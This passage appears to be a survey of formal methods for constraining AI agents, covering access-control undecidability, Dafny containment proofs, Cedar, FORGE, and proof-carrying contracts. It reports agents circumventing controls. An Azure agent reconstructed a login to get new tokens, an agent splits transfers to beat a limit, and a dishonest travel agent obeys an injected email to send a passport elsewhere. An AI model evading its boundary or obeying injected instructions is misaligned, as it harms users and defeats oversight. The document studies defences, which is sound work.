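Harrison and colleagues modeled a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A command leaks a right if it puts the right in a cell that didn't contain it, and a starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands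 leads to a leak. Many leaks are legitimate, since an owner may share a file on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the table before checking safety. Otherwise, a table that includes Alice and her agent would count as unsafe merely because Alice could grant the agent the right herself.

The proof builds a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the machine's current state becomes another right, held only by the subject at the machine's current position. One command carries out each move by deleting the old symbol and state and entering the new ones. When the machine reaches the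 end of the tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine safety for every access-control system.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li give an example in which a user owns a file, and the only command that grants the right to read requires the granter to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it. They also corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem, and showed that it is also undecidable whether a right can appear anywhere it was absent at the start.

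The difficulty arises for agents that can share files, create other agents or grant permissions. MiniScope largely avoids it because only Alice's decisions change the permissions.

*SoK* (2025) argues for a different kind of undecidability. An agent with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict whether it will take a particular sensitive action. The paper concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. That conclusion is too strong for a system with a boundary, because the monitor can check each call when it arrives without predicting whether the agent will try to delete Alice's mail.

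### Policies that an algorithm can analyze

An algorithm can decide whether a system can leak a right if the system is restricted enough. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but they considered such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, though the calculation may take impractically long. Forbidding commands to remove rights doesn't make the question decidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, describes a useful exception to the undecidability theorem that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year. An algorithm can decide the security of their system in time proportional to the system's size.

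Designers of policy languages for agents face the same choice. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that a policy may be easy to enforce and impossible to analyze. Its example language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. A monitor could enforce a policy written in this language call by call, but no algorithm can determine for every such policy whether it would ever block anything.

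The remedy is to restrict the policy language to a decidable fragment, in which policies compare counters only with fixed numbers and further restrictions limit how rules interact. Policies in this fragment can still require authentication before access, cap the number of messages to each recipient, or forbid sending after Alice has withdrawn permission. A rule that the agent may send no more messages than Alice has approved would fall outside the fragment, because it compares two counters. *Trident* (2026) also restricts its language so that the checks at the start of a task always finish. Its policies have finitely many states and keep remembered values in typed registers.

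*Tether* (2026) takes another approach, in which a user supplies a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. A language model then tries either to write a Lean proof that the system can't reach the bad state or to find a sequence of actions that reaches it. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the model can't cause a false theorem to be accepted. If the search runs out of time, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample. Automated help is useful because realistic policies are long. The one in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules, plus lists of exceptions.

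### Tested, statistical and universal guarantees

A precise claim may still have weak support. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by the adversarial situations they cover. Empirical guarantees cover tested inputs, distributional guarantees cover a specified distribution of inputs, and universal guarantees cover every action the model could take.

If Alice's developer tries 720 injected emails and none causes an unauthorized deletion, the test shows only that those 720 attempts failed. More failed attempts wouldn't prove the deletion guarantee either, though a single successful one would disprove it. Moon and Varshney classify ordinary sandboxes as empirically supported, because people audit them without proving them correct. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly a decade.

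A statistical guarantee needs an assumption about where the inputs come from. If the 720 emails were independent random samples from the attacks Alice will face, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below

1 − 0.05<sup>1/720</sup> ≈ 0.4%

or about one attack in 240. Moon and Varshney mention C<sup>3</sup>LLM, which calculates confidence intervals of this type for whole conversations, and BEAVER, which computes firm bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a given rule. Such figures help to estimate losses from ordinary errors. They are less informative about an attacker, who doesn't choose emails at random.

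A universal guarantee lets Alice conclude that no model output will lead to an unauthorized deletion, as long as the assumptions hold. She doesn't need to estimate how often the model attempts one, and the conclusion still holds if she upgrades to a more capable model. Containment verification aims to provide this guarantee by proving the boundary software correct for every action the model could request.

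MiniScope states its guarantee as a game that covers every language model. Zhu and colleagues support this claim with a written argument about the design, which is weaker support than a machine-checked proof would be. Their experiments measured permissions, delays and prompts, but did not test the game.

Moon and Varshney's ranking also compares only the situations covered, not the assumptions. Their universal guarantee applies to effects that pass through the verified boundary and does not cover flaws in the operating system or hardware. A test of the complete system can expose some of these flaws. Suppose Alice's mail service deletes a message that its specification says it should only archive. A proof that assumes the service meets its specification won't reveal the fault, but a developer can find it by archiving a test message and then looking for it.

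## Proving the boundary software for every model output

A guarantee that covers every possible model output can't depend on predicting the model. Moon and Varshney's containment verification therefore assumes the model may request any action and proves that the boundary still emits only effects the policy allows. The boundary here is the agentic framework, the ordinary program that runs the agent's loop and carries out its requests.

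The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language in which developers state conditions alongside their code and a verifier tries to prove them. The model appears in the Dafny code as a method that returns a value of type `Action` but has no body. Since the verifier can't tell how the method chooses a value, it has to prove the conditions for every value the method could return. `Action` lists every kind of request the framework accepts and the arguments each one takes. A framework for Alice's mail agent might accept four kinds: read a message, create an event, delete a message and finish.

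### States, actions and events

Moon and Varshney describe the boundary as a labeled transition system (S, A, E, s<sup>0</sup>, →):

- S is the set of states. A state might hold the configured limits and a record of the calls so far.
- A is the set of actions the model can emit.
- E is the set of boundary events. These are effects on the outside world, plus a "no effect" event for rejected actions.
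- s<sup>0</sup> is the initial state.
- → is the set of possible steps. Each step starts in a state *s*, receives an action *a*, emits an event *e* and ends in a state *s*′.

Every state must have at least one step for every action, so the boundary always has some response.

The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. Suppose Alice's policy forbids deletion and the model asks to delete a message. The request is only an action, so the step satisfies the policy if the boundary responds with "no effect" and violates it if the boundary emits a deletion. Because Π includes the states, it can express rules that depend on history. For example, to limit the agent to ten new calendar events, we would have the state count them and Π require the count in *s*′ to be at most ten.

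This kind of policy can require that an email go to an address on a list, but it can't require that the email be truthful, because none of the four parts of a step records whether a text is true.

### Matching the program to a simpler model

Safety is easier to prove for a short description than for software with logs, queues and error handling. Containment verification therefore uses two transition systems that accept the same actions. The abstract system *M* briefly describes safe behavior, and the concrete system *I* describes in more detail how the boundary operates. Their states and events differ, so each has its own version of the policy, Π<sub>M</sub> and Π<sub>I</sub>.

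A relation R pairs abstract states with the concrete states they represent, and a relation Q does the same for events. For Alice, the abstract state might be the number 3, and R would pair it with any concrete state whose log contains three new calendar events. *I* refines *M* if these conditions hold:

- **Start:** R pairs the two initial states.
- **Step:** whenever the systems are in paired states and *I* can take a step on action *a*, *M* can take a step on the same action that emits a paired event and ends in a paired state.
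- **Safety:** if the step in *M* satisfies Π<sub>M</sub>, the matching step in *I* satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>.

Suppose a bug makes the concrete system *I* send an email whenever it fails to create an event. If the abstract system *M* has no step that sends email, Dafny rejects the proof because nothing in *M* matches the faulty step. *M* may allow steps that *I* never takes, because these are harmless.

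### The soundness theorem

The theorem assumes that *I* refines *M*, and that every step of *M* satisfies Π<sub>M</sub> for every sequence of actions. It concludes that every step of *I* satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>, whatever produces the actions. The proof is short:

1. Take any run of *I*, with actions a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on.
2. The start condition pairs the initial states.
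3. Suppose the states are still paired after *i* steps, and *I* takes its next step on a<sub>i</sub>. By the step condition, *M* can take a matching step on a<sub>i</sub>, after which the states are paired again. By induction, the matching continues for the whole run.
4. The matching steps form a run of *M* with the same actions. Each of them satisfies Π<sub>M</sub>, because *M* is safe for every sequence of actions.
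5. By the safety condition, each step of *I* satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>.

This argument does not depend on where the actions came from, so the theorem covers a model that plans a deception over hundreds of calls as well as one that chooses actions at random. Proving that *M* is safe takes a separate induction, in which Dafny checks that the initial state is safe and that no step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one.

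Most of the difficulty is outside the theorem, in writing two systems, two policies and two relations that describe the real software and the safety its users want.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about events in a model of the boundary. Applying it to a running agent requires effect exclusivity, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified boundary. Every external effect must also appear in the model as an event. If Alice's agent can open its own network connection, it can send email without producing any event. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't protect her. Agents find such routes. Azure SRE Agent, for example, reconstructed a login procedure to get new GitHub tokens.

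Dafny can't prove effect exclusivity, because the assumption concerns everything outside the verified code. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework on top of a sandbox, which is needed to block the other routes. The trusted base also includes the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. It doesn't include the model, its training or its prompt.

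### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph whose nodes perform tasks such as querying a model or reading a file. Each node returns a label that determines which node runs next. The proof covers the dispatch loop that moves from node to node, with an interface of four action types.

The policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and run only up to a maximum number of steps. Dafny proved that the model of the loop obeys all three for every sequence of actions.

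The file rule requires only that the text of every recorded path start with the workspace's path. A path that meets this rule can still lead to a file outside the workspace, because a folder in the workspace may be a link to a folder elsewhere in the file system. The tool rule requires a tool to be on the list but doesn't restrict its arguments.

The theorem also covers only the concrete transition system, not the running program. That system doesn't describe concurrency, timing or hardware. Dafny checks an executable version of the loop against the system and compiles the loop to Python. Moon and Varshney then tested the Python with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests give some assurance about the compiler but don't prove it correct.

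### Checking specifications written by AI

Writing specifications and proofs by hand has kept formal verification rare, so Moon and Varshney automated the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and proof. A model that can read the code might write a specification that just restates what the code does. To prevent this, they used an "information barrier", where the model writing the safety property is given only a description of the interface and a template listing the kinds of effects to restrict.

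Each specification then had to pass three tests before the final proof attempt:

- **Resolution:** Dafny must parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** Dafny must reject a version in which most of the proof is missing. If that version passed, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- **Discrimination:** Dafny must reject a version into which a language model has inserted a plausible error. If that version passed, the specification couldn't distinguish a faithful model of the software from a faulty one.

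After a failure, the system may repair the proof but not the main theorem, so it can't succeed by weakening the claim.

The experiment ran two workflows, each with and without the information barrier, for four runs. Every path through the workflows passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2–2.5 seconds per path. Producing the specifications and proofs used 1.6–3.4 million tokens per run. The runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens than those with it because the model also received the source code.

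### A safety condition with nothing to check

One of the accepted specifications left an important effect unrestricted, namely which documents the agent could read. It was for the second workflow, which answered questions by looking up documents and whose code kept a list of those the agent was allowed to read. The template had fields for file reads, tool calls and steps, but none for documents.

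Without the information barrier, the model had information showing that document reads were not tool calls, so it left the tool-call record empty. The specification still required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, but an empty record meets that requirement automatically. No condition restricted which documents the agent could read.

Dafny accepted the proof, and all three tests passed. The vacuity and discrimination tests target the structural part of the proof, which includes the requirement that the length of the history match the step count. Damaging that part made the proof fail, as the tests required, but neither test checked whether each safety condition had anything to apply to.

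With the barrier hiding the code, the model recorded document reads in the tool-call field, so the condition did restrict those reads, though under a misleading name. The barrier helped in this case only because the model found a usable substitute in the template. Moon and Varshney say the system still needs to test that every record used in a safety condition can become non-empty.

Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that someone has to read the specification even after a proof checker has accepted it.

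### Why a shell tool weakens the proof

The guarantee is strongest when the interface is narrow. If `Action` has no entry for deleting mail, and no other entry can have that effect, the agent cannot request a deletion. With a general shell tool, `Action` includes an entry such as "run this command", and one command can delete files, start programs or contact servers. The proof can still establish that the agent called only approved tools, but if the shell is one of them, it guarantees almost nothing about the effects of those calls.

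A rule that checks the command's text would be unreliable, as with `git push`, so protection depends on the sandbox around the shell. A tool that evaluates arbitrary code causes the same problem.

This is a serious limit for coding agents, because much of their usefulness comes from the shell. An agent that only reads mail and creates events loses little without shell access. Wider interfaces also need more proof cases, and nobody has yet shown that the method scales from PocketFlow's four action types to a framework with dozens.

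### Other parts of the boundary

Researchers have also applied formal methods to policy engines, monitors and agent skills. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes an authorization language from Amazon Web Services whose developers combined proofs with large-scale testing. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) specifies limits for agents that probe websites for security flaws. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that takes into account what influenced each action. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to certify skills before an agent loads them.

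These projects differ in how much of their claim a proof checker has verified:

| | Proved and checked by machine | Argued on paper | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow | The model of the loop emits only allowed events | | The compiled Python |
| Cedar | Seven properties of a model of the engine | | The production code, against the model |
| Alignment contracts | A model of the monitor never exceeds its contract | | Nothing |
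| FORGE | Nothing | The monitor blocks every action the policy denies | Attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Agent skills | Nothing | Skills stay within their declared permissions | A simpler version of the method |

### Cedar

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a user or program to perform an action on a resource, under stated conditions. Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Disselkoen and colleagues modeled the engine in Lean and proved, among other properties, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that the engine denies a request if no permit policy applies, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

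The longest proof concerns the validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them. The engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. This is dangerous for a forbid policy, because a misspelled field name could disable the prohibition and let a permit policy allow the request. The proof shows that a policy the validator accepts will never cause a type error if requests have the declared format. Work on this proof exposed four bugs, including the validator running forever on some inputs.

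Customers use a separate engine written in Rust, which has about 15,700 lines; the Lean model has about 1,700. Disselkoen and colleagues judged in 2024 that tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet adequate, so they run both versions on millions of random inputs each day and investigate any disagreement. This and related random testing found 21 bugs.

The tests also missed at least nine bugs, all since fixed. In one, the Rust code handled the `in` operator incorrectly. Policies use this operator to check whether a user belongs to a group, so an error in it could wrongly grant or deny access. A proof about the model couldn't reveal this bug because it was only in the production code.

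Cedar now controls agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, as AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026). The AgentCore gateway blocks any call that no policy permits and hides tools that the policies would always deny.

Automated analysis can find mistakes in the policies themselves. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, which is impossible. In another example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200. The analysis reports that the new rule is more permissive, although the added condition makes it look stricter. The new rule permits a discount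 on 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

Cedar's analysis considers single requests, whereas the proofs in *Tether* cover whole sequences of calls. Neither shows that a policy matches its author's intentions. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model writes Cedar policies and revises them when Cedar's tools find an error or counterexample. The system met the formal target it was given in all 221 tasks of its benchmark. In a test of how well it captured intent, its policy was equivalent to a reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly.

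### Alignment contracts

Suppose a company hires a security firm to test its website, and the firm uses an agent. The agent may contact any subdomain of example.com, but only with the request types GET and HEAD, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. It may make at most 10,000 requests and may send reports only to the firm's dashboard. David and colleagues turn such an agreement into a contract. A monitor allows an effect only if it meets five conditions:

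- its target is in scope
- the contract allows that kind of effect
- the contract doesn't explicitly forbid it
- the total cost so far, including this effect, is within budget
- any declared data it carries goes to an approved destination.

If a page on example.com redirects the agent to another company's site, the monitor blocks the next request because its target is out of scope. The monitor blocks it whether the agent followed the redirect by mistake or obeyed a planted instruction.

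The central theorem is that, for every finite sequence of proposed effects, the effects the monitor allows satisfy the contract. The proof goes through the sequence one effect at a time. Rejecting an effect leaves the record unchanged, and allowing one adds only an effect that has just met all five conditions. Lean has checked this proof.

The theorem follows almost directly from the monitor's definition, and unlike the PocketFlow proof, it has no refinement step connecting it to more detailed software. Its assumptions are more informative than the theorem itself. Every effect of the modeled kinds must reach the monitor before it happens, and the monitor must receive a correct description of it. Operating-system checks alone can't provide that description for the website agent, because encryption hides whether a request is a GET, so the monitor has to examine the request before encryption.

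The monitor also does not check the content of allowed requests, so a secret hidden inside one would get through unless other software declares it. David and colleagues provide no enforcement software or measurements of effectiveness.

### FORGE

FORGE's policies can depend on what influenced an action. The monitor keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links from each item to those that may have affected it. Policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules whose evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts. One example is:

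`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule denies action *a* if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Further rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the links. If an agent reads a supplier's document and then a confidential file, both labels reach its next email, and FORGE blocks the email if the recipient is external. FORGE treats every model response as dependent on everything in the model's history, so it may also block an email that contains nothing secret.

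Palumbo and colleagues argue that the design ensures enforcement because an action runs only after the monitor approves it. This argument requires the monitor to check every action (complete mediation) and the graph to be accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover network traffic that bypasses the libraries FORGE monitors, and some programs that run several tasks at once may leave the graph incomplete when the monitor makes a decision. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has used a proof assistant to check the monitor's code or a model of it.

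In tests on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent that also received repeated reminders of the user's request, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The 0.9% includes some attempts that FORGE had blocked. Excluding them, the rate was 0.2%, and the remaining attacks affected the agent's final text response, which FORGE didn't check. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with FORGE, compared with 83.7% without it.

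Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct a mistake and try again. Much of the benefit probably depends on the policy fitting the task, since Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline's own rules into Datalog.

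### Verified agent skills

Metere's proposal covers both a skill's instructions and any scripts. Each skill has a manifest that declares the permissions it needs, and the proposal checks the skill in three ways. A program analyzes the scripts to find every effect they could have. The function that carries out tool calls accepts only requests for declared permissions. Finally, a search looks for any session, up to a fixed length, in which something changes without an approved entry in the log.

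In Metere's example, a skill downloads web pages and summarizes them. Its manifest declares network access and file reading, but the analysis finds that the script also writes pages to a temporary folder. The skill's operator must then declare the file-writing permission or change the script.

Metere gives only informal proof sketches for the theorems, and the main theorem doesn't follow from the definitions. The definition of containment forbids undeclared permissions from appearing in a session, even in a request that the software denies, but a model can always output such a request. The argument supports the weaker and more useful claim that the request never takes effect.

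The published code is also simpler than the methods in the theorems. It finds effects in scripts by matching text patterns, which can miss an effect written in an unexpected way, whereas the theorem requires an analysis that misses none. The code replaces the logical solver with a search through every possible sequence of requests. Ten permissions and eight requests give about 214 million sequences, which a computer can search. But the example has three permissions and sessions of up to 100 requests, which give 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, sequences, too many to search. All 53 unit tests pass, but they check the simpler code, and only on selected cases.

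The difference matters because once a skill reaches the top certification level, FORMAL, the software stops asking a person to approve the irreversible actions declared in the skill's manifest. An effect that the pattern matching missed could then occur without a proof ruling it out or a person approving it.

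## Requiring a proof for each action

Developers complete a proof like PocketFlow's before the agent starts, and that proof covers the boundary software. The agent can also be required to prove, each time it requests a tool call, that the call stays within the agreed limits. The boundary software then only has to check the agent's proof.

### Code that carries its own proof

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997 for people who run programs they didn't write. As *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) explains, the producer attaches a proof that the program satisfies a safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The first such proofs showed that machine code never accesses memory outside its assigned regions.

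A certifying compiler can produce a program and its proof together. According to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), the user doesn't have to trust the producer or verify the compiler. If a faulty compiler produces an unsafe program, the proof fails the check. For simple properties, the proof may consist only of notes about data types, as in Java. *Keel* (2026) applies the method to BPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, using a proof checker that is itself verified.

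Proof-carrying code works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, a sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute. Finding a proof may require a long search and new intermediate results. A finished formal proof lists every step, so the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker can therefore be small, in keeping with economy of mechanism, and it doesn't have to become more sophisticated when the provers do.

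A software supplier normally creates the proof once, at compile time, as *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* describes. An agent needs a new proof for every call, because the state of its task keeps changing.

### The contract and the Airlock

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this division of labor to tool calls. The parties to a task sign a formal contract, and a program called the Airlock blocks any tool call without a valid proof that the contract will still hold. The parties may be a person and their assistant, or a client and a company whose agent the client can't inspect.

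In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three constraints must hold at every moment:

- Committed spending, including fees, is at most €2,000.
- The family's passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds a €300 fee for the agency. It pays the fee once the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family. An AI model rates the hotels from photos and reviews, using a prompt that both parties fix when they sign.

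The agency's agent runs in a sandbox inside the Airlock. It has five tools, which let it rate a hotel, book a hotel, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. The Airlock keeps the passport, and the agent never sees its contents. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running, so they don't need to trust whoever hosts it.

### What the agent has to prove

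Each tool comes with a model of its effects, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if a call with input *i* starting in state *s* could pass through or end in state *s*′. The model has to include states halfway through the call, every answer an outside service might give, and changes the call didn't cause, such as a hotel canceling a booking. It may also include states that never occur in practice.

The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. If the agent could choose the statement, it could prove something true but irrelevant. Let C(s) mean that state *s* satisfies the contract's constraints, and let *v* be the part of the state that the agent can see. Ciliberto and colleagues call the statement an obligation. It requires two things of every active state *s* that matches *v* and satisfies C:

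- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one *s*′.
- C(s′) holds for every *s*′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

The agent must consider every matching state because the contract may hide information from it. The first condition is needed because a call with no modeled outcomes would automatically meet the second. The empty tool-call record in Moon and Varshney's experiment caused a similar problem. The first condition also lets a contract restrict when the agent can use a tool. For example, the model for claiming the fee has no outcomes until the trip is booked and the visa granted, so the agent can't prove the obligation before then.

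If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call once and returns the result. Otherwise the call does not run, and the agent receives an error message giving the reason. The agent can then correct the proof or try a different call.

The world may change while the agent looks for a proof. During that time, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that waits, corrects the state or ends the contract. For instance, it ends the travel contract if waiting longer might mean missing the deadline. Each request specifies the view it relies on and how many control steps may pass before the call starts. If more steps pass, the request expires. The proof must cover every state the allowed steps could lead to. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time but can make the obligation harder to prove.

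### From one call to the whole run

The compliance theorem states that the constraints hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. It has four assumptions:

- **Sound checking:** the checker accepts a proof only if the statement is true.
- **Coverage:** each model includes every state that the real operation can reach, including temporary states and outside changes.
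- **Start and control:** the control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraints, and never breaks them afterwards.
- **Execution integrity:** the Airlock runs operations one after another without gaps, records the state after each, and runs only the exact call that the agent proved safe.

The proof is an induction over operations, meaning control steps and tool calls:

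1. The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the constraints.
2. Suppose the next operation also begins in such a state. If it is a control step, the constraints continue to hold by the third assumption, together with coverage.
3. If it is a tool call, the checker has accepted a proof of its obligation, so the obligation is true. The state in which the call starts is one of those the obligation covers. Every state in the tool's model therefore satisfies the constraints, and by coverage the real call can't reach any other state.
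4. The operation ends in a state that satisfies the constraints, and the next operation begins there.

The argument also covers a call that never returns, because it applies to every state during the call. It doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or how the agent found its proofs.

The agent could still undermine coverage if it had another way to act. For example, if it could delete messages directly while a mail tool was running, the tool's model would have to include those deletions. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore isolate the agent so that it can act only through the Airlock, much as effect exclusivity requires for PocketFlow. The theorem is about the state as the tools report it, so it protects the family in the real world only if that state describes the world accurately (fidelity) and the constraints are enough for the safety the family wants (adequacy).

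### A session with the travel agent

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agency's agent isn't entirely honest. It first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for €260. The price is well within the budget, but the hotel has no recorded rating yet. The obligation is therefore false, so a sound checker can't accept any proof of it.

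The agent then requests a rating for the Belvedere and gets a 5. To book the hotel, it would have to prove that 5 is at least 7. It asks again and still gets a 5, because the contract reuses the recorded rating when the hotel and the evidence are the same.

Hotel Aurora gets a rating of 8, and the agent requests one night there for €900. The amount is a cap that includes fees, so the proof is simple. Committed spending rises from zero to at most €900, which is below €2,000. The hotel's rating is above 7, and the booking doesn't send the passport to anyone. The Airlock makes the booking, which leaves €1,100 for the other two nights.

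Next the agent downloads its mail and finds a message that appears to come from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to an address other than the consulate's. The agent believes the message and requests a call to send the passport there. The obligation is that the passport will have gone only to the consulate. This call would make that false, so the Airlock refuses it.

The Airlock doesn't have to recognize that the message is a prompt injection, or determine whether the agent was deceived, made a mistake or was trying to steal the passport, because the request and the obligation would be the same in each case. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, has to judge whether the user consented to an action, and sometimes gets this wrong. The agent also can't paste the passport into another message, because it never has the contents. But the Airlock blocks an injected instruction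 only if following it would break the contract. A message could still get the agent to choose an expensive hotel with a rating of 8, as long as the price was within the budget.

Finally, the agent claims its fee too early, and the Airlock rejects the call because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate has the passport and has granted the visa, the same call succeeds, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family. This protects the agency too, since the family can't withhold payment for finished work.

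The hotel constraint guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7, and an AI model produces that rating. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to get a favorable rating. Recording the result stops the agent from asking the model again until it gets a higher rating, but doesn't make the rating accurate.

### More freedom than fixed rules

Progent, Cedar and FORGE apply rules that a person or model has written before a call arrives. To show that such rules keep a system safe, their author must consider every situation in which a permitted call might do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It is easy to require that the car not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. Under a proof-carrying contract, the parties write the requirement itself and describe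 what the tools can do. The agent then has to justify only the calls it wants to make.

A fixed limit of €666 a night would protect the family's budget, because three nights would cost at most €1,998. But it would prevent the agent from booking the Aurora for €900, even if the other two nights cost €500 each and the total was only €1,900. The travel contract allows this plan without requiring the agent to prove the whole plan in advance.

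More generally, Ciliberto and colleagues show that their obligation is the most permissive safe condition, in the sense that no safe rule based on the same view and tool models could allow a call that it excludes. But the agent must also find the proof, so a fixed rule may allow some safe calls that the Airlock refuses.

The budget example understates what fixed rules can do. A rule can also keep a running total, as David and colleagues' alignment contracts do, and would then allow the Aurora too. Proofs are more useful when the constraint is too complicated for a program to decide at the time of the action. The Airlock only has to check that the proof it receives is valid, not decide whether the obligation is true, so the parties can use any constraint they can state precisely.

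### The cost of contracts and proofs

This freedom means that no algorithm can decide every obligation such contracts can produce. Even when a proof exists, the agent may not find it before its request expires, in which case the Airlock refuses a safe call. The agent can use a separate theorem prover instead of its own language model to find the proof, without adding the prover to the trusted base.

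An overly cautious tool model can also block useful work. If the booking tool's model allowed hotels to add unlimited fees, the agent could never prove that a booking would stay within €2,000. The travel contract avoids this by treating each booking amount as a cap on all charges. The agent can then make bookings, but the guarantee holds only if the booking service never charges more than the cap.

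Someone also has to write the constraints and tool models, and prove that the control step preserves the constraints. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules to reduce this work. For example, a payment module could come with a proof of the most a payment can cost, and contracts with different budgets could all use that proof. Developers who combine modules must check that running one module doesn't cause changes that another module's model rules out.

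They also suggest that AI agents could draft contracts from people's descriptions and look for cases that satisfy the wording but not the intention. In one of their examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match. They leave developing and testing such agents to future work.

### What Lean has checked

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, with explicit assumptions. This greatly reduces the chance of a logical error in the results Lean has checked. Lean can't establish that a tool's model matches the real booking service, or that the agent has no other way out of its sandbox.

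They report no measurements of real agents working under a contract. The travel session is an illustration, and its proof scripts are only schematic. Nobody has shown how often an agent can find the necessary proofs in time, or how much computation the search would take. Obligations like those in the travel contract involve only simple arithmetic and a few cases, which Lean's existing automation can often handle. Constraints that involve a lot of hidden information are likely to be harder.

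Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that a future evaluation count completed tasks and refused calls as well as violations. It should also measure how much work it takes to write the contract, and test for outcomes that satisfy the contract but not the people who signed it.

### Letting a solver decide

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check each action without relying on the agent for a proof. The agent submits a structured action to the Airlock, which uses ordinary code to translate it into a logical formula. An SMT solver then checks whether the action, the current state and the safety rules can all hold together. The system runs the action if they can, and blocks it if they contradict one another. Wu and colleagues have the Airlock write the formula because a model might offer a proof that doesn't match the action it takes.

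In one test, an agent may transfer at most 500 units of money in total. It tries to send more by splitting the sum into small transfers, each within the limit. The solver tracks the total and blocks the first transfer that would push it over 500. The agent also tries to raise the limit, which requires a privilege level of 10, but its level is 1.

The solver decided every case correctly for the five models that produced valid runs. A rule checker that considered each action separately was only 50% accurate for four of the five. The accuracy of a language model acting as judge ranged from 43.3% to 100%. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision. Wu and colleagues built these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform on varied tasks with many tools.

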